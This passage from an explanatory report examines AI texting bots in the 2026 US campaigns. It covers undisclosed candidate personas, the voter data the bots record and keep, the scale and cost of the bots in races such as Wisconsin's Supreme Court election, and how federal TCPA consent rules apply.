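A candidate who orders a persona cannot raise Chan's objection. On one view, that means there is no impersonation, because the candidate has chosen to communicate this way, as politicians choose speechwriters. Kloiber made a version of this argument about the letters, telling the Lexington Herald-Leader, "This is me writing them a letter with the help of these tools."

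A candidate's consent answers the usual complaint about AI doubles, which is that they use someone's name in ways that person never approved. In October 2025, for example, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi, who had refused to debate in person. A Hashmi spokesperson called this a "failed use of deepfakes" in a statement to McClatchy News, published by the Miami Herald. Consent also matters to the law, since the Federal Election Commission concluded in 2024 that its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers AI, according to Times News. It matters to some AI companies too, which forbid customers to pose as candidates without permission.

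But even the candidate's consent covers less than it appears to. Ruiz can approve the persona, its instructions and every document in its file without approving the text Dana gets at midnight.

Ruiz's consent also doesn't help Dana, who wants to know who is writing. Reid's audience knew that the opponent on stage was an AI, and Wiener billed ConnieChan.ai as a parody. Those projects may have wronged Hashmi and Chan, but they did not depend on fooling anyone. A bot that writes as the candidate without disclosing that it is a bot can fool the voter even if the candidate approved it, and Ruiz cannot consent to that on Dana's behalf.

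Kloiber responded to this as well, saying that readers could tell. One recipient, Diane Arnson Svarlien, who translates Euripides, called the letter "instantly recognizable" as AI work and found it funny. Kloiber was glad that people were identifying it so easily. But if the campaign wanted people to know, it could have added a line at the bottom to inform everyone, including those who are worse at spotting AI prose than a professional translator. AI writing is also harder to recognize in a text with two friendly sentences about a hospital than in a letter with a paragraph about Greek tragedy.

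### Staff have always written for candidates

The best defense of an undisclosed persona is that voters already receive similar messages. Politicians' staff draft their letters, and a machine may add the signature. Fortune (2024) reported that campaigns and other groups sent mass texts in 2024 that began "It's Nancy Pelosi. I need you to see this," or that appeared to come from Tim Walz just after a debate. Few people can have believed that Walz typed the message himself. If these practices are acceptable, it is not obvious why a better-informed text in Ruiz's name should be worse.

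A staff-written mass text is one message sent to everyone on the list, and its writer can be asked about it, while a persona writes thousands of messages that nobody has read before they go out. Voters can also tell when they have received a mass text. But when a reply responds to the 50-minute drive to the emergency room that Dana mentioned a moment ago, Dana has good reason to think a person is writing.

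Before campaigns used bots, texts signed by famous politicians were usually appeals for money, and volunteers who answered voters' questions usually gave their own names. A bot that writes as the candidate without disclosing that it is a bot holds conversations with voters under the candidate's name.

Letters from a congressional office are a closer match, since staff write individual replies and the member signs them. Someone who gets one may be wrong about who wrote it, but is usually right that a person in the office read the original letter and could act on it. When a bot writes as the candidate, the voter may be wrong about that too. Dana might tell Ruiz about a husband's cancer treatment, believing that Ruiz or someone who works for Ruiz is reading, when nobody is.

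## What the bots record about voters and how campaigns use it

A campaign that texts voters with a bot gets a written record of everything they tell the bot. Subtext advertises this as a reason to buy IONCandidate, saying campaigns can group voters by what they have said instead of guessing from demographics. Vendors have said much less about who else can read these records and when they are deleted.

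### From a phone number to a profile

A voter's record starts before the bot sends its first text, with the voter-file entry and its modeled scores. Aristotle (2026), a company that sells voter data, says in its privacy policy that its sources include motor vehicle departments and social networks.

Once the voter replies, the system stores both sides of the exchange. It needs the text during the conversation but doesn't have to keep it afterwards.

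Campaign staff can't read thousands of conversations, so software turns them into labels. An operator can have an LLM fill in a form for each conversation, recording which issues the voter raised, whether they support the candidate and are likely to vote, what language they used, and whether they asked for the texts to stop. Vendors' descriptions mention some of these labels. Subtext refers to tags for sentiment (how favorable or hostile a message sounds) and to "qualifying intent," sales jargon for judging what a person is ready to do. A software directory's entry for *PubSent*, the old name of Convos, lists topic extraction and a sentiment score out of 100.

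Some of these labels are far more reliable than others. Software can easily identify the language or a plain STOP. Support is harder to judge, because a voter who writes "great, another politician who's going to save the hospital" may be sarcastic. A sentiment score can mislead even when the software gets the tone right, since someone furious about a closed hospital may strongly support the candidate.

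The software can then add up the labels by issue or district. Tom Carroll told Deseret News that Convos shows campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. Splitting the totals by area can leave few conversations in each. The roughly 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin would average about 140 for each of the state's 72 counties, and many rural counties would have far fewer.

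A campaign can use totals to change what it sends to everyone. If hundreds of people ask who will pay for the hospital, Ana Ruiz's staff can write an answer, add it to the knowledge base and put it in the next mass text. The campaign can also use the labels on one person's record to change what it sends that person.

### One voter's record, before and after

The Ruiz campaign might store the following information about Dana, the invented voter who texted about the closed hospital, the cost of reopening it and her husband's cancer treatment.

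| | Before the first text | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Party score | 51 out of 100 | 51 out of 100 |
| Turnout score | 58 out of 100 | 58 out of 100 |
| Main issue | Taxes (a model's guess) | Hospital closure |
| Support for Ruiz | Unknown | Leaning yes (a model's guess) |
| Language | English (assumed) | English |
| Opted out | No | No |
| Personal details | None | 50 minutes from an ER; husband has cancer and lost his insurance |
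| Next text | General message on taxes | Invitation to a town hall on the hospital |

Without the conversation, Dana would have received the same message on taxes as everyone else with middling scores. Instead, she gets an invitation she might want, and closer to the election the campaign might send her a reminder to vote. If she had told the bot she would never vote for Ruiz, the campaign would probably have dropped her from its list. That saves money, but the campaign also hears less from people who disagree with it.

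The campaign could use the same record to send Dana a much less welcome text, such as a fundraising appeal about families who lose their insurance during cancer treatment. She might think it was a coincidence, or she might realize that the campaign had kept her information.

No vendor appears to have published a real record about a voter together with the text message based on it. It is also uncertain how much this kind of tailoring helps. Jackson and Martin's *Forget Deepfakes* (2024), which is based on interviews with political professionals, notes that academics still disagree about how powerful targeted messages are.

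### What a canvasser would have written down

Campaigns kept notes on voters long before they had bots. A canvasser typically marks a voter's support on a short scale, ticks an issue or two and perhaps adds a line of comment. Volunteers who text leave a fuller record. The *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Jon Kiper for Governor, a New Hampshire campaign whose volunteers sent each text themselves, states that the campaign records its messages and voters' responses. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden campaign was testing AI to sort volunteers' notes from doorsteps, phone calls and texts.

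Campaigns already stored replies and sorted them automatically before they used bots, but the bots let them collect far more free text than volunteers could. Jackson and Martin saw the same advantage in Ashley, the 2023 phone bot, because software could transcribe and summarize every call.

Bots can also record more private details than canvassers do. A canvasser who heard about the cancer treatment would probably just write "health care." The bot's log includes the illness and the lost insurance in Dana's own words. It also includes private information about her husband, who never received a text or agreed to have his information recorded. A campaign could use software to remove details about health, money and family before saving a conversation, but Subtext promises to capture every exchange and mentions no such step in its announcement.

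### Why the replies are not a poll

Aaron Sheeks, the head of aKillion, said in Subtext's announcement that candidates could use IONCandidate to "collect real polling data automatically." That claim goes too far, because a texting bot collects replies from whoever chooses to answer, while a pollster tries to reach a sample that resembles the electorate and asks everyone the same questions.

Suppose that of the 40,000 people on Ruiz's list, 10,000 care most about health care and 30,000 care most about prices. If 3% of the health care group and 1% of the prices group reply, the campaign has 300 conversations with each. Its totals will show the two issues tied, although three times as many people on the list care most about prices. Texting ten times as many people would still produce a tie if the reply rates stayed the same.

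Few voters replied to the bots in 2026, so the replies may not represent everyone the campaigns texted. Fewer than 1% of the people texted in Wisconsin wrote back, and even Vector Political's reply rate was 5% to 10%. Telephone polls also get few answers, and pollsters correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. A campaign could do the same using the ages and party scores in its voter file. But the file doesn't show how angry people are about a hospital or how willing they are to text a machine, so the campaign can't correct for either.

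The opening text also biases the replies. Ruiz's opening question is about health care, so most of the replies will be too. The choice of recipients also skews the replies, since the Wisconsin texts went to supposedly undecided voters. CBS News reported that some bots were also trying to change people's minds. If a voter texts "ok sounds good" after six messages of approved talking points, the campaign has learned little about what the voter thought beforehand.

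The bots' conversations with voters resemble a focus group more than a poll, a comparison that Shamaine Daniels, the candidate who used Ashley, made to Jackson and Martin. Focus groups are not representative either, but campaigns use them to discover things they hadn't thought to ask about. If 40 people bring up the drive to the emergency room, Ruiz learns that the drive is a problem, but not how many voters share it. The price also appeals to small campaigns. Daniels said that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost much less.

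### Who owns and keeps the transcripts

Subtext has disclosed that IONCandidate links conversations to the voter file, almost certainly the campaign's own copy and not the state's registration roll. The company's announcement does not cover who owns the transcripts, how long anyone keeps them or which company's model processes them. aKillion, Convos and Vector Political do not appear to have disclosed these details publicly either, though their contracts with clients may cover them.

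The choice of model matters because an operator that rents an LLM from another company has to send that company each conversation. Operators can easily disclose this. For example, the privacy policy of AI Andrew, a chatbot that imitates the AI researcher Andrew Ng, says that Google's Gemini writes its replies and Anthropic's Claude extracts insights from conversations. It also says that Google's terms prohibit Google from training models on the messages.

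It is also unclear whether one campaign can benefit from what voters told another. Subtext promises that targeting gets "smarter" as the platform holds more conversations. That could mean each campaign learns more about its own voters, or that aKillion's software learns from all its clients.

Political data companies usually settle such questions in their contracts. The terms of PDI (2022), a voter file supplier, cover clients' content, data retention and a license that the client grants to PDI. The voters whose data is involved are not parties to these contracts.

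Data retention is a bigger problem for campaigns than for most organizations, because campaigns shut down. After the election, Dana's messages could pass to a party or a consultant, or stay on a vendor's server. Kiper's policy bars sharing data for other people's marketing and allows sharing it with vendors that help run the campaign, but it sets no date for deleting messages. Voters can ask to be removed from the campaign's volunteer contact lists or opt out of texts, but neither erases what they wrote. The campaign also has to keep the number of anyone who opts out to avoid texting it again.

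Some texting companies make firmer promises. Politicians use a platform called Community to text their followers. Its head, Diankha Linear, told Fortune (2024) that nobody outside the politician's organization sees what people write and that the company never sells it. But those followers sign up for the texts, while a campaign that works from a voter file texts people who did not sign up.

### The case for listening

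Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI." His campaign used texting bots anyway because it wanted people to feel "seen and listened to," though he said this was probably its most complicated decision. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that the firm was "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before."

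Campaigns short of volunteers tend to skip people who live far apart or rarely vote. Michael Tesler, a political scientist quoted in UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), thought AI might help campaigns learn what voters care about and get more of them to vote. Daniels told Jackson and Martin that the campaign's platform might have been much different with such a tool in earlier races.

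The privacy objection is that conversations that used to disappear now become data for consultants. Jackson and Martin add that the practice could spread to state and local races, where campaigns have rarely had good data on voters. Voters also have little idea who is collecting the data. "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that," Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told Javaid about the prospect of texting with an AI.

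Listening to voters is a good reason to collect totals but a weaker reason to keep transcripts under people's names. Ruiz can learn that the hospital matters in the county from counts and some typical comments, so the campaign could delete the names within weeks. It needs Dana's name only to follow up with her or to send her different texts. Following up on a request for help benefits Dana, while choosing the message most likely to win her vote mainly benefits the campaign.

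### How far privacy law reaches

The United States has no comprehensive federal consumer privacy law, as Foley & Lardner's *U.S. State Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law Comparison* (2026) points out. Some states have their own, which generally let people see and delete the data a company holds about them. Ifrah Law's *U.S. Privacy Law Update by State* (2026) lists 24 such laws, 20 of them in force by July. Wisconsin and West Virginia are not on the list, so the Taylor texts and Parsi's went to voters in states without such a law.

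Most of these state privacy laws exempt nonprofits. Ifrah Law lists Colorado, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota and Oregon as states whose laws apply to most nonprofits, and says New Jersey's law is unclear on this point. But an exemption for charities does not necessarily protect a candidate's committee. Some states treat charities differently from other tax-exempt groups, including political organizations, according to the law firm Wiley's *New State Privacy Laws May Apply to Nonprofit Organizations* (2024).

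Virginia and Connecticut explicitly exempt campaigns from their privacy laws. The Code of Virginia exempts nonprofit organizations, which it defines to include "any political organization," according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A Connecticut bill that extended the state's privacy law to many smaller businesses also exempted candidate, party and political committees, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*. The bill took effect on 1 July 2026, during the midterm campaign.

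Even without an exemption, a campaign may fall outside the law. Many of the statutes apply only to those who "conduct business" in the state or offer products or services there, and who also handle data on a minimum number of residents, often 100,000. A statewide campaign could easily pass that number, but it is less clear whether asking for votes counts as conducting business.

Privacy laws are more likely to cover vendors than campaigns, because vendors are companies. The law firm Whiteford advises that for-profit suppliers to political groups are less likely to be exempt and may have to write privacy duties into their contracts with clients. Texas and Nebraska, however, largely exempt small businesses, which can include small vendors. The laws also tend to place the main duties on whoever decides how to use the data, and a vendor can argue that the campaign decides. If Dana asks the vendor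 to delete her messages, it may refer her to the Ruiz campaign, which can refuse if it is exempt.

Jackson and Martin want a federal privacy law that covers campaigns and political action committees. In *Safeguarding Free Speech in the Data Age* (2025), the American Association of Political Consultants argues that privacy laws should instead exempt political committees, advocacy groups and their vendors. If the laws do cover them, the association opposes limits on how much data campaigns collect and keep, and any requirement to name everyone with access to it. It argues that such rules would restrict political speech.

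That argument is strong for names and addresses, because a campaign needs them to find and speak to voters. It is much weaker for keeping Dana's account of her husband's cancer after the election, when the campaign has nothing left to say to her.

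## How many campaigns used the bots, and what they cost

The company Convos had roughly 50 clients by July, but reporters have named only a few campaigns that used any company's texting bot. The best-documented case is from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 7 April, seven months before the midterms. Defend Our Courts, the outside group supporting Chris Taylor, used a Convos bot to text more than 1.1 million people.

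### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

Taylor and Maria Lazar, both appeals court judges, were competing for a ten-year term. The state's court elections in 2023 and 2025 had drawn huge attention, but this time liberals would keep their majority whoever won. PBS Wisconsin described a poll in which most people did not know whom they would support.

Defend Our Courts tried a bot less than two months before the vote. Joe Bachman, who co-founded the group, told Wisconsin Public Radio that he sought out Convos after seeing that most residents were still unsure. In 2025, the group raised $5 million to support three Democratic-aligned justices in Pennsylvania, all of whom won.

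The group texted voters it had identified as undecided. It must have used the label loosely, because 1.1 million people is almost three quarters of the 1.5 million who voted. People who don't know either candidate are less likely to vote, so many of those texted probably didn't.

The message began, "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?" According to the message, voters could ask the virtual assistant at any time before voting on Tuesday.

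A spokesperson for Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that the campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race" and that voters should examine the candidates independently. A voter who got a wrong answer from the bot about Taylor's record would therefore have had to complain to Defend Our Courts.

Taylor beat Lazar 60% to 40%, a margin of about 305,000 votes. That is roughly 30 times the number of people who answered the bot, by the group's count, so the conversations did not decide the race.

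### What counts as a reply

Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 people responded, and Deseret News reported more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Both figures probably count everyone who wrote back. If so, the reply rate was at least 0.9%, or about one person in 110.

Neither outlet says what counted as a reply. A text to a million strangers normally brings thousands of requests to stop. If the total includes those requests, far fewer than 10,000 people asked the bot anything. If it doesn't, well over 0.9% of recipients wrote back in some form.

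Vector Political's numbers are harder to interpret. Marty Santalucia told Javaid in July that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per 100 texts. But Javaid also reports that 5% to 10% of people respond to the firm's texts. If each text had gone to a different person, the firm would have received 125,000 to 250,000 replies at that rate.

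One possible explanation is that the firm texted the same people repeatedly. If it sent each person five texts, the 2.5 million texts would have reached 500,000 people, and a 5% reply rate would have produced 25,000 conversations, the middle of Santalucia's range. At a 10% reply rate, the same number of conversations would require about ten texts per person, which is a lot even for a political campaign. The total may also include the bot's own replies, but six replies in each of 25,000 conversations would add up to only 150,000 texts.

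The firm may also count any reply as a response but only a real exchange as a conversation. In that case, between 8% and 24% of the people who replied would have gone on to have a conversation, which is also believable. Or the 5% to 10% figure may describe the firm's better programs rather than its average. Santalucia's published remarks don't make clear which explanation is right, so the totals are safer to use for anything that depends on how many texts a campaign has to send.

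Long conversations were even rarer. Going by Javaid's figures, 10% to 20% of the firm's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations reached ten or more texts. That would be 2,000 to 6,000 conversations, or at most about one for every 400 texts sent.

Subtext advertises a "peak" response rate of 4.77% for IONCandidate and calls this nearly five times the industry standard for political mobilization. Because that is a peak, the typical rate must be lower. The product also answers people who text the campaign first, and they are more willing to talk than strangers from a voter file. Subtext's comparison implies that ordinary political texts get a response rate of about 1%, which is a more useful figure and close to what the Convos bot got in Wisconsin.

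The comparison is rough because the lists and messages differed, but it shows no sign that offering voters a conversation with an AI made many more of them write back. Andrew Missey of Convos told Campaigns & Elections that some people were reluctant to text with an AI and that the company was "still working on getting people comfortable."

### What a conversation cost

Neither Wisconsin Public Radio nor Deseret News reported what Defend Our Courts paid Convos. The price of ordinary mass texting gives some idea of the cost, because a campaign has to send the opening texts whether a bot or a volunteer answers the replies. Scale to Win (2024), whose co-chief executive opposes the bots, advertised 1.5 cents per SMS segment in June 2024, with no setup or monthly fees. Phone networks carry texts in segments of up to 160 characters.

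The Wisconsin message was about 190 characters long, which makes two segments, or 3 cents. At that price, one text to each of 1.1 million people would cost $33,000, or $3.30 per reply if 10,000 people replied. The cost per reply would be lower if more people replied and higher if the group texted people more than once.

The same 3 cents gives very different results for the other reply rates.

| Program | What the rate measures | Rate | Opening texts per reply or conversation |
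|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts | People who replied, out of people texted | At least 0.9% | Up to $3.30 |
| Vector Political's totals | Conversations, out of texts sent | 0.8% to 1.2% | $2.50 to $3.75 |
| Vector Political's stated rate | People who replied, out of people texted | 5% to 10% | $0.30 to $0.60 |
| Subtext's peak | Advertised response rate | 4.77% | $0.63 |

The last column assumes one text per person, except for Vector Political's totals, where the number of texts is known. The totals are therefore a better guide to the firm's costs. If Vector Political texted everyone five times to reach its 5%, it paid for five texts per person, not the one assumed.

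The replies cost little to generate and send. If the bot sent four replies of two segments each in each of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations, sending them would cost $1,200 at Scale to Win's price. Running the LLM would add $400 if it cost a cent per reply. Conversations that last for hours cost more, but there are few of them. The large unknown is the vendor's fee, which could easily exceed the cost of the computing.

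Paying people to answer would cost more. At five minutes per conversation, 10,000 conversations would take about 830 hours, which would cost nearly $17,000 at $20 an hour. A bot could therefore save a campaign up to about $15,000 before the vendor's fee. The campaign would still spend $33,000 on the opening texts, most of it on people who never answer. A campaign with enough volunteers would save nothing on wages, although a bot might reply faster and keep better records.

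Small campaigns could still afford a bot. If Ana Ruiz, the hypothetical candidate, sent one such text to 40,000 people, she would spend $1,200 and get about 360 replies at the Wisconsin reply rate. Unless the vendor charged a minimum fee, she would pay the same $3.30 per reply as a group that can raise millions.

### From 10 campaigns towards 100

Convos launched in 2025 and worked with 10 political campaigns that year. Tom Carroll told Javaid that the company was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached roughly half of that by July. Fivefold growth in a year is fast, but about 50 clients is still a small number. About 470 seats in Congress were on the ballot in November, most with two major-party candidates, so even if all 50 clients were congressional campaigns, they would have been only about 5% of the total. Convos also worked outside congressional races, as it did in Wisconsin.

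Carroll's count comes from a company that was looking for more clients, and no final total for the year seems to be public. Aaron Sheeks of aKillion, another vendor, told Javaid that many of the company's clients were running for office but didn't give a number. Four days before the election, CBS News reported that a "growing number of campaigns" were experimenting with AI text conversations.

One of them was the House campaign of Ace Parsi, the Democrat who felt uneasy about AI but wanted voters to feel heard. Parsi was running against Riley Moore, the Republican incumbent, in the second district of West Virginia, one of the most Republican states in the country. He had also drafted a proposal to block new data centers that local people did not support, even though the bots depend on data centers. He could consistently do both, since he wanted residents to have a say and was not trying to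 ban AI, but the tension helps explain why he called the decision so complicated.

Moore won. That says little about the bot, because a Democrat would probably have lost the district with or without one.

### Republicans adopted AI faster

Experts told Javaid that Republicans were taking up AI faster than Democrats. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, reported in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, found that 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily in their work, compared with 49% of Democratic consultants.

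The survey covers every use of AI, so a consultant who drafts emails with ChatGPT counts the same as one who runs a texting bot. Most of the Republican uses that Axios describes don't involve texting voters. Strategists were making ads, scanning social media for trends, and polling simulated voters, which are AI programs set up to answer as members of the public might. One Republican operative said AI agents that would persuade voters by phone were still to come.

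The two best-documented uses of texting bots in 2026 were on the Democratic side, in Wisconsin and in Parsi's campaign. Two cases are too few to show that Democrats used the bots more. Republican campaigns may have said less about them, or reporters may have found a reluctant Democrat more interesting to write about. The survey doesn't show that Republicans used more texting bots either.

The wider gap has several explanations. Axios reports that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about what AI could do to their jobs. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whose nonprofit encourages conservative campaigns to adopt new technology, told Javaid that the main political arguments about AI concern its environmental footprint and its effect on workers and unions. Both are awkward for Democrats. "We just don't have that on the right," Wilson said. Parsi's data center proposal suggests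 Wilson had a point about the environmental argument, though Parsi still used a bot.

Santalucia thought Democratic campaigns were more hesitant about new technology in general, but the Obama and Sanders campaigns were early to adopt political texting. A hesitation specific to AI seems more likely. Javaid also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats were less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. That may make Democratic candidates more nervous about how their own voters would react.

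Party rules may also have affected how many campaigns used the bots. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, according to Axios. An official said staff use of AI had risen in 2026 under this policy. The ban applied to the committee's own employees. Candidates hire their own vendors, so the ban could discourage campaigns from buying a bot but could not prevent them. Axios describes the White House's digital team, which posts AI-generated attacks on critics, as setting the tone for the Republican Party.

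### Why nobody has a total

Nobody seems to have published a count of the campaigns that used texting bots, before the election or in the month after it. No public register lists them, and many of the vendors' clients avoided publicity. Those clients have little reason to come forward after the election, especially if they plan to use the bots again.

Campaigns have to list their spending in campaign finance reports. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* found several payments to AI companies in these reports, but none of the payments shows that anyone was texting voters with a bot. Colin Allred's Senate campaign in Texas spent $191.88 on Otter.ai, a transcription service. The committee of Melissa Chaudhry, a Democrat running for Congress in Washington state, paid $220.70 for OpenAI software. Texas Defense PAC, which supports legal gambling, reported $2,614 in payments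 to Anthropic.

Campaign finance filings are a poor way to count bots. A payment to Anthropic could cover almost any office task. A payment for a bot might go to a consultant, or to a texting company that also sells ordinary mass texts, under a description such as "text messaging." MFStrategies, the Democratic firm that partnered with Convos, offered its own clients priority access to the bot. If a campaign bought the service through such a firm, its report could list only the firm, and a search of the filings for Convos would miss that campaign.

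Even on a generous guess, the bots sent a small share of political texts in 2026. If each of Convos's 50 or so clients had texted as many people as Defend Our Courts did, they would have sent about 55 million opening texts. One estimate put all political texts that year in the tens of billions by early October. Even if the total were only 10 billion, 55 million would be about half of one percent of it. Adding Vector Political's 2.5 million texts barely changes that share. Unless other vendors were running far larger programs unnoticed, most voters who got many political texts in 2026 never got one from a bot that could reply.

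## Federal consent rules for automated political texts

In 2026, federal law usually let a campaign text people in its voter file without their prior consent, and it let a bot answer anyone who replied. The main law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), requires consent for texts from an autodialer. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, software that texts people from a stored list has generally not counted as an autodialer.

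### What the TCPA prohibits

The consent rule was written for phone calls and doesn't mention texts or AI. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* requires the "prior express consent" of the person called before anyone uses an autodialer, or an artificial or prerecorded voice, to "make any call" to a mobile phone, except in emergencies. An autodialer is equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator and then dial them. The FCC, which writes the detailed rules, has counted texts as calls since 2003.

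Federal consent rules also cover political texts. People who get an illegal text can sue for $500 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, and a judge can triple the award if the sender broke the law knowingly. At $500 each, the 1.1 million people whom Defend Our Courts texted in Wisconsin would be owed $550 million.

The FCC can also impose fines, but it has trouble collecting them. Between 2018 and late 2023, it referred nine cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued payment in two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Class actions are probably a greater risk to campaigns.

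### How Duguid narrowed the law

Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him about attempts to log in to one. He sued, arguing that any system that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer. Facebook replied that its system did not use a random or sequential number generator. They disagreed about whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" in the law's definition of an autodialer applied to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce."

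In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an autodialer under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. All nine justices agreed that Facebook should win. The Court noted that Congress had worried about machines that dialed emergency lines at random or tied up all of a business's consecutive numbers. Duguid argued that equipment could qualify just by storing and dialing numbers, but that reading would also have covered virtually every modern cell phone. He warned that number generators might soon be obsolete, leaving the law with little to regulate. The Court answered that it could not update the statute.

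Ana Ruiz, the invented candidate, has a list of 40,000 numbers from a voter file. Her software did not generate the numbers, so it is not an autodialer under *Duguid*, and she does not need consent to text them, even if some turn out to belong to other people. Some accounts still get this wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (2024) described federal law as banning systems that automatically dial a list without consent, which is roughly the reading the Supreme Court rejected in *Duguid*.

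Plaintiffs can still argue that a list-based system is an autodialer. A footnote in *Duguid* mentions equipment that uses a random number generator to choose the order for calling a stored list. Plaintiffs built cases on that footnote, but in 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *Borden v. eFinancial* that the equipment must generate the phone numbers themselves. The statute also refers to equipment's "capacity", which could cover a platform that can generate numbers but never does. Another appeals court rejected that argument the same year in *Elizabeth Panzarella v. Navient Solutions Inc*, because the caller had not used any such capacity. These decisions do not bind courts in the rest of the country.

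### Why campaigns still press send

P2P texting has a different defense. In *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), nine months before *Duguid*, the FCC ruled that a platform is not an autodialer if a person has to send each text. The FCC did not approve any particular platform, because it lacked the facts to confirm that the platforms worked as the companies described.

Consumer groups objected that the human involvement in P2P texting was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless." The FCC replied that Congress had not meant to stop every type of unwanted call. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) and others then asked for a review of the ruling. Their filing, *Consumer Groups Application for Review P2P*, argued that companies had created P2P texting platforms only to evade the TCPA.

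A campaign that uses P2P texting therefore has two defenses and needs only one. *Duguid* is the stronger defense because it is a Supreme Court interpretation of the statute's text. The other defense, that a person pressed send, relies on an FCC test, and the statutory definition of an autodialer does not mention human involvement.

Campaigns had reasons to keep the second defense anyway. The FCC's guide for campaigns, *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, last reviewed in March 2025, still lists consent as a requirement for autodialed political texts but not for manual ones, and it does not mention *Duguid*. Phone carriers also have their own consent rules. And a few hours of clicking costs little compared with a potential liability of $500 per text.

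A bot makes the P2P defense harder to use because it sends replies without a person. The FCC's ruling covers platforms that cannot send more than one message without a person. If people send the Ruiz campaign's opening texts by hand and the same platform sends replies automatically, an opponent could argue that the whole platform falls outside the ruling. Using separate systems for the opening texts and the replies might avoid this problem. *Duguid* protects both kinds of text, as long as the numbers come from a list.

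### Do-not-call rules and fundraising

The National Do Not Call Registry does not cover political texts. It restricts "telephone solicitations," which the U.S. Code defines as calls or messages that encourage people to buy, rent or invest in something. Asking for a vote does not fit that definition, and the FCC's guide confirms that campaign calls and texts are exempt.

A request for a donation probably does not fit either, because a donor is not buying property, goods or services. The statute does not mention political donations, so this conclusion depends on its general wording. The Congressional Research Service explains that consent to an autodialed text must be in writing if the message contains an advertisement. A plain appeal for $40 is unlikely to count as one, so ordinary consent should be enough.

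Merchandise is a harder case because a text offering a Ruiz T-shirt for $25 encourages the purchase of goods, even if the campaign treats the money as a contribution. The definition excludes messages from a "tax exempt nonprofit organization," and a campaign committee might qualify because it pays no tax on contributions. A cautious campaign would not offer merchandise in texts to strangers.

The autodialer rule still covers fundraising, as it does every other kind of message. If Ruiz used a real autodialer, she would need consent both to ask for money and to tell people where to vote.

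### The rules applied to Dana's conversation

The campaign first texts Dana, the invented voter, using a number from the voter file. Under *Duguid*, it does not need her consent, whether a volunteer or the software sends the message. Who sends it matters only if the campaign needs the peer-to-peer (P2P) defense. The main uncertainty is whether a court would find that some part of the platform counts as a number generator.

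**The automatic reply.** Dana writes that the hospital has closed, and the bot answers. The bot's reply is even less likely to need consent, because the software is answering one number that has just contacted it. Even if the platform were an autodialer, Dana has arguably consented. The FCC has long held that people who "knowingly release their telephone numbers" for a purpose have invited calls for that purpose. Dana did not give the campaign her number, but she asked for a response by answering a text that ends "Just reply."

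The FCC's 2020 ruling does not address automated replies, so this is an inference from its general rule. The inference is weaker when a voter writes "Who is this?", which invites only one answer, or "leave me alone", which invites none. It is also unclear whether someone who thinks she is texting Ruiz has agreed to texts from a bot, though this question does not arise if the bot introduces itself as an AI.

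Three weeks later, the campaign's software picks out everyone who mentioned the hospital and invites them to a town hall. It is still using a stored list, so it still does not need consent under *Duguid*. If it did, Dana's earlier reply would have to cover the new message. The FCC's rulings on schools and health care providers require a message to be closely related to the purpose for which the person gave the number. A town hall about the hospital seems close enough, but a request for money is more doubtful.

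The FCC has decided that an intermediary can only convey consent that the person gave, so the Ruiz campaign could not consent on Dana's behalf to texts from another candidate. If Dana gives up her number, her consent does not cover its next owner. A national database tracks reassigned numbers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that senders have no general duty to check it before texting.

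If a campaign needed a voter's consent to text her, it has to honor her request to stop. *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the words that automatically count as a request: "stop," "quit," "end," "revoke," "opt out," "cancel" and "unsubscribe." Other reasonable wording can also count. FCC rules allow one text confirming the request, as long as it contains no promotion. A bot that answers "STOP" with "Before you go, did you know our candidate would reopen the ER?" would break that rule.

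If the campaign never needed Dana's consent, her rights are much weaker. The FCC writes in its guide that callers "must" honor a request to stop calls and texts that require consent, but only that campaigns "should" honor a STOP for political texts in general. After *Duguid*, the TCPA may therefore give Dana no way to end texts that a campaign sends from a list. A campaign would be foolish to rely on this, since more texts would annoy her and risk a lawsuit.

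The FCC has also delayed part of its rule on withdrawing consent. In 2024 it decided that a request to stop one type of message should end all robocalls and robotexts from that caller, even on unrelated matters. Banks complained that their departments run separate systems, and the FCC postponed the requirement for a year. In January 2026 the FCC was considering changes to the rule, so it postponed the requirement again, to 31 January 2027, in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026).

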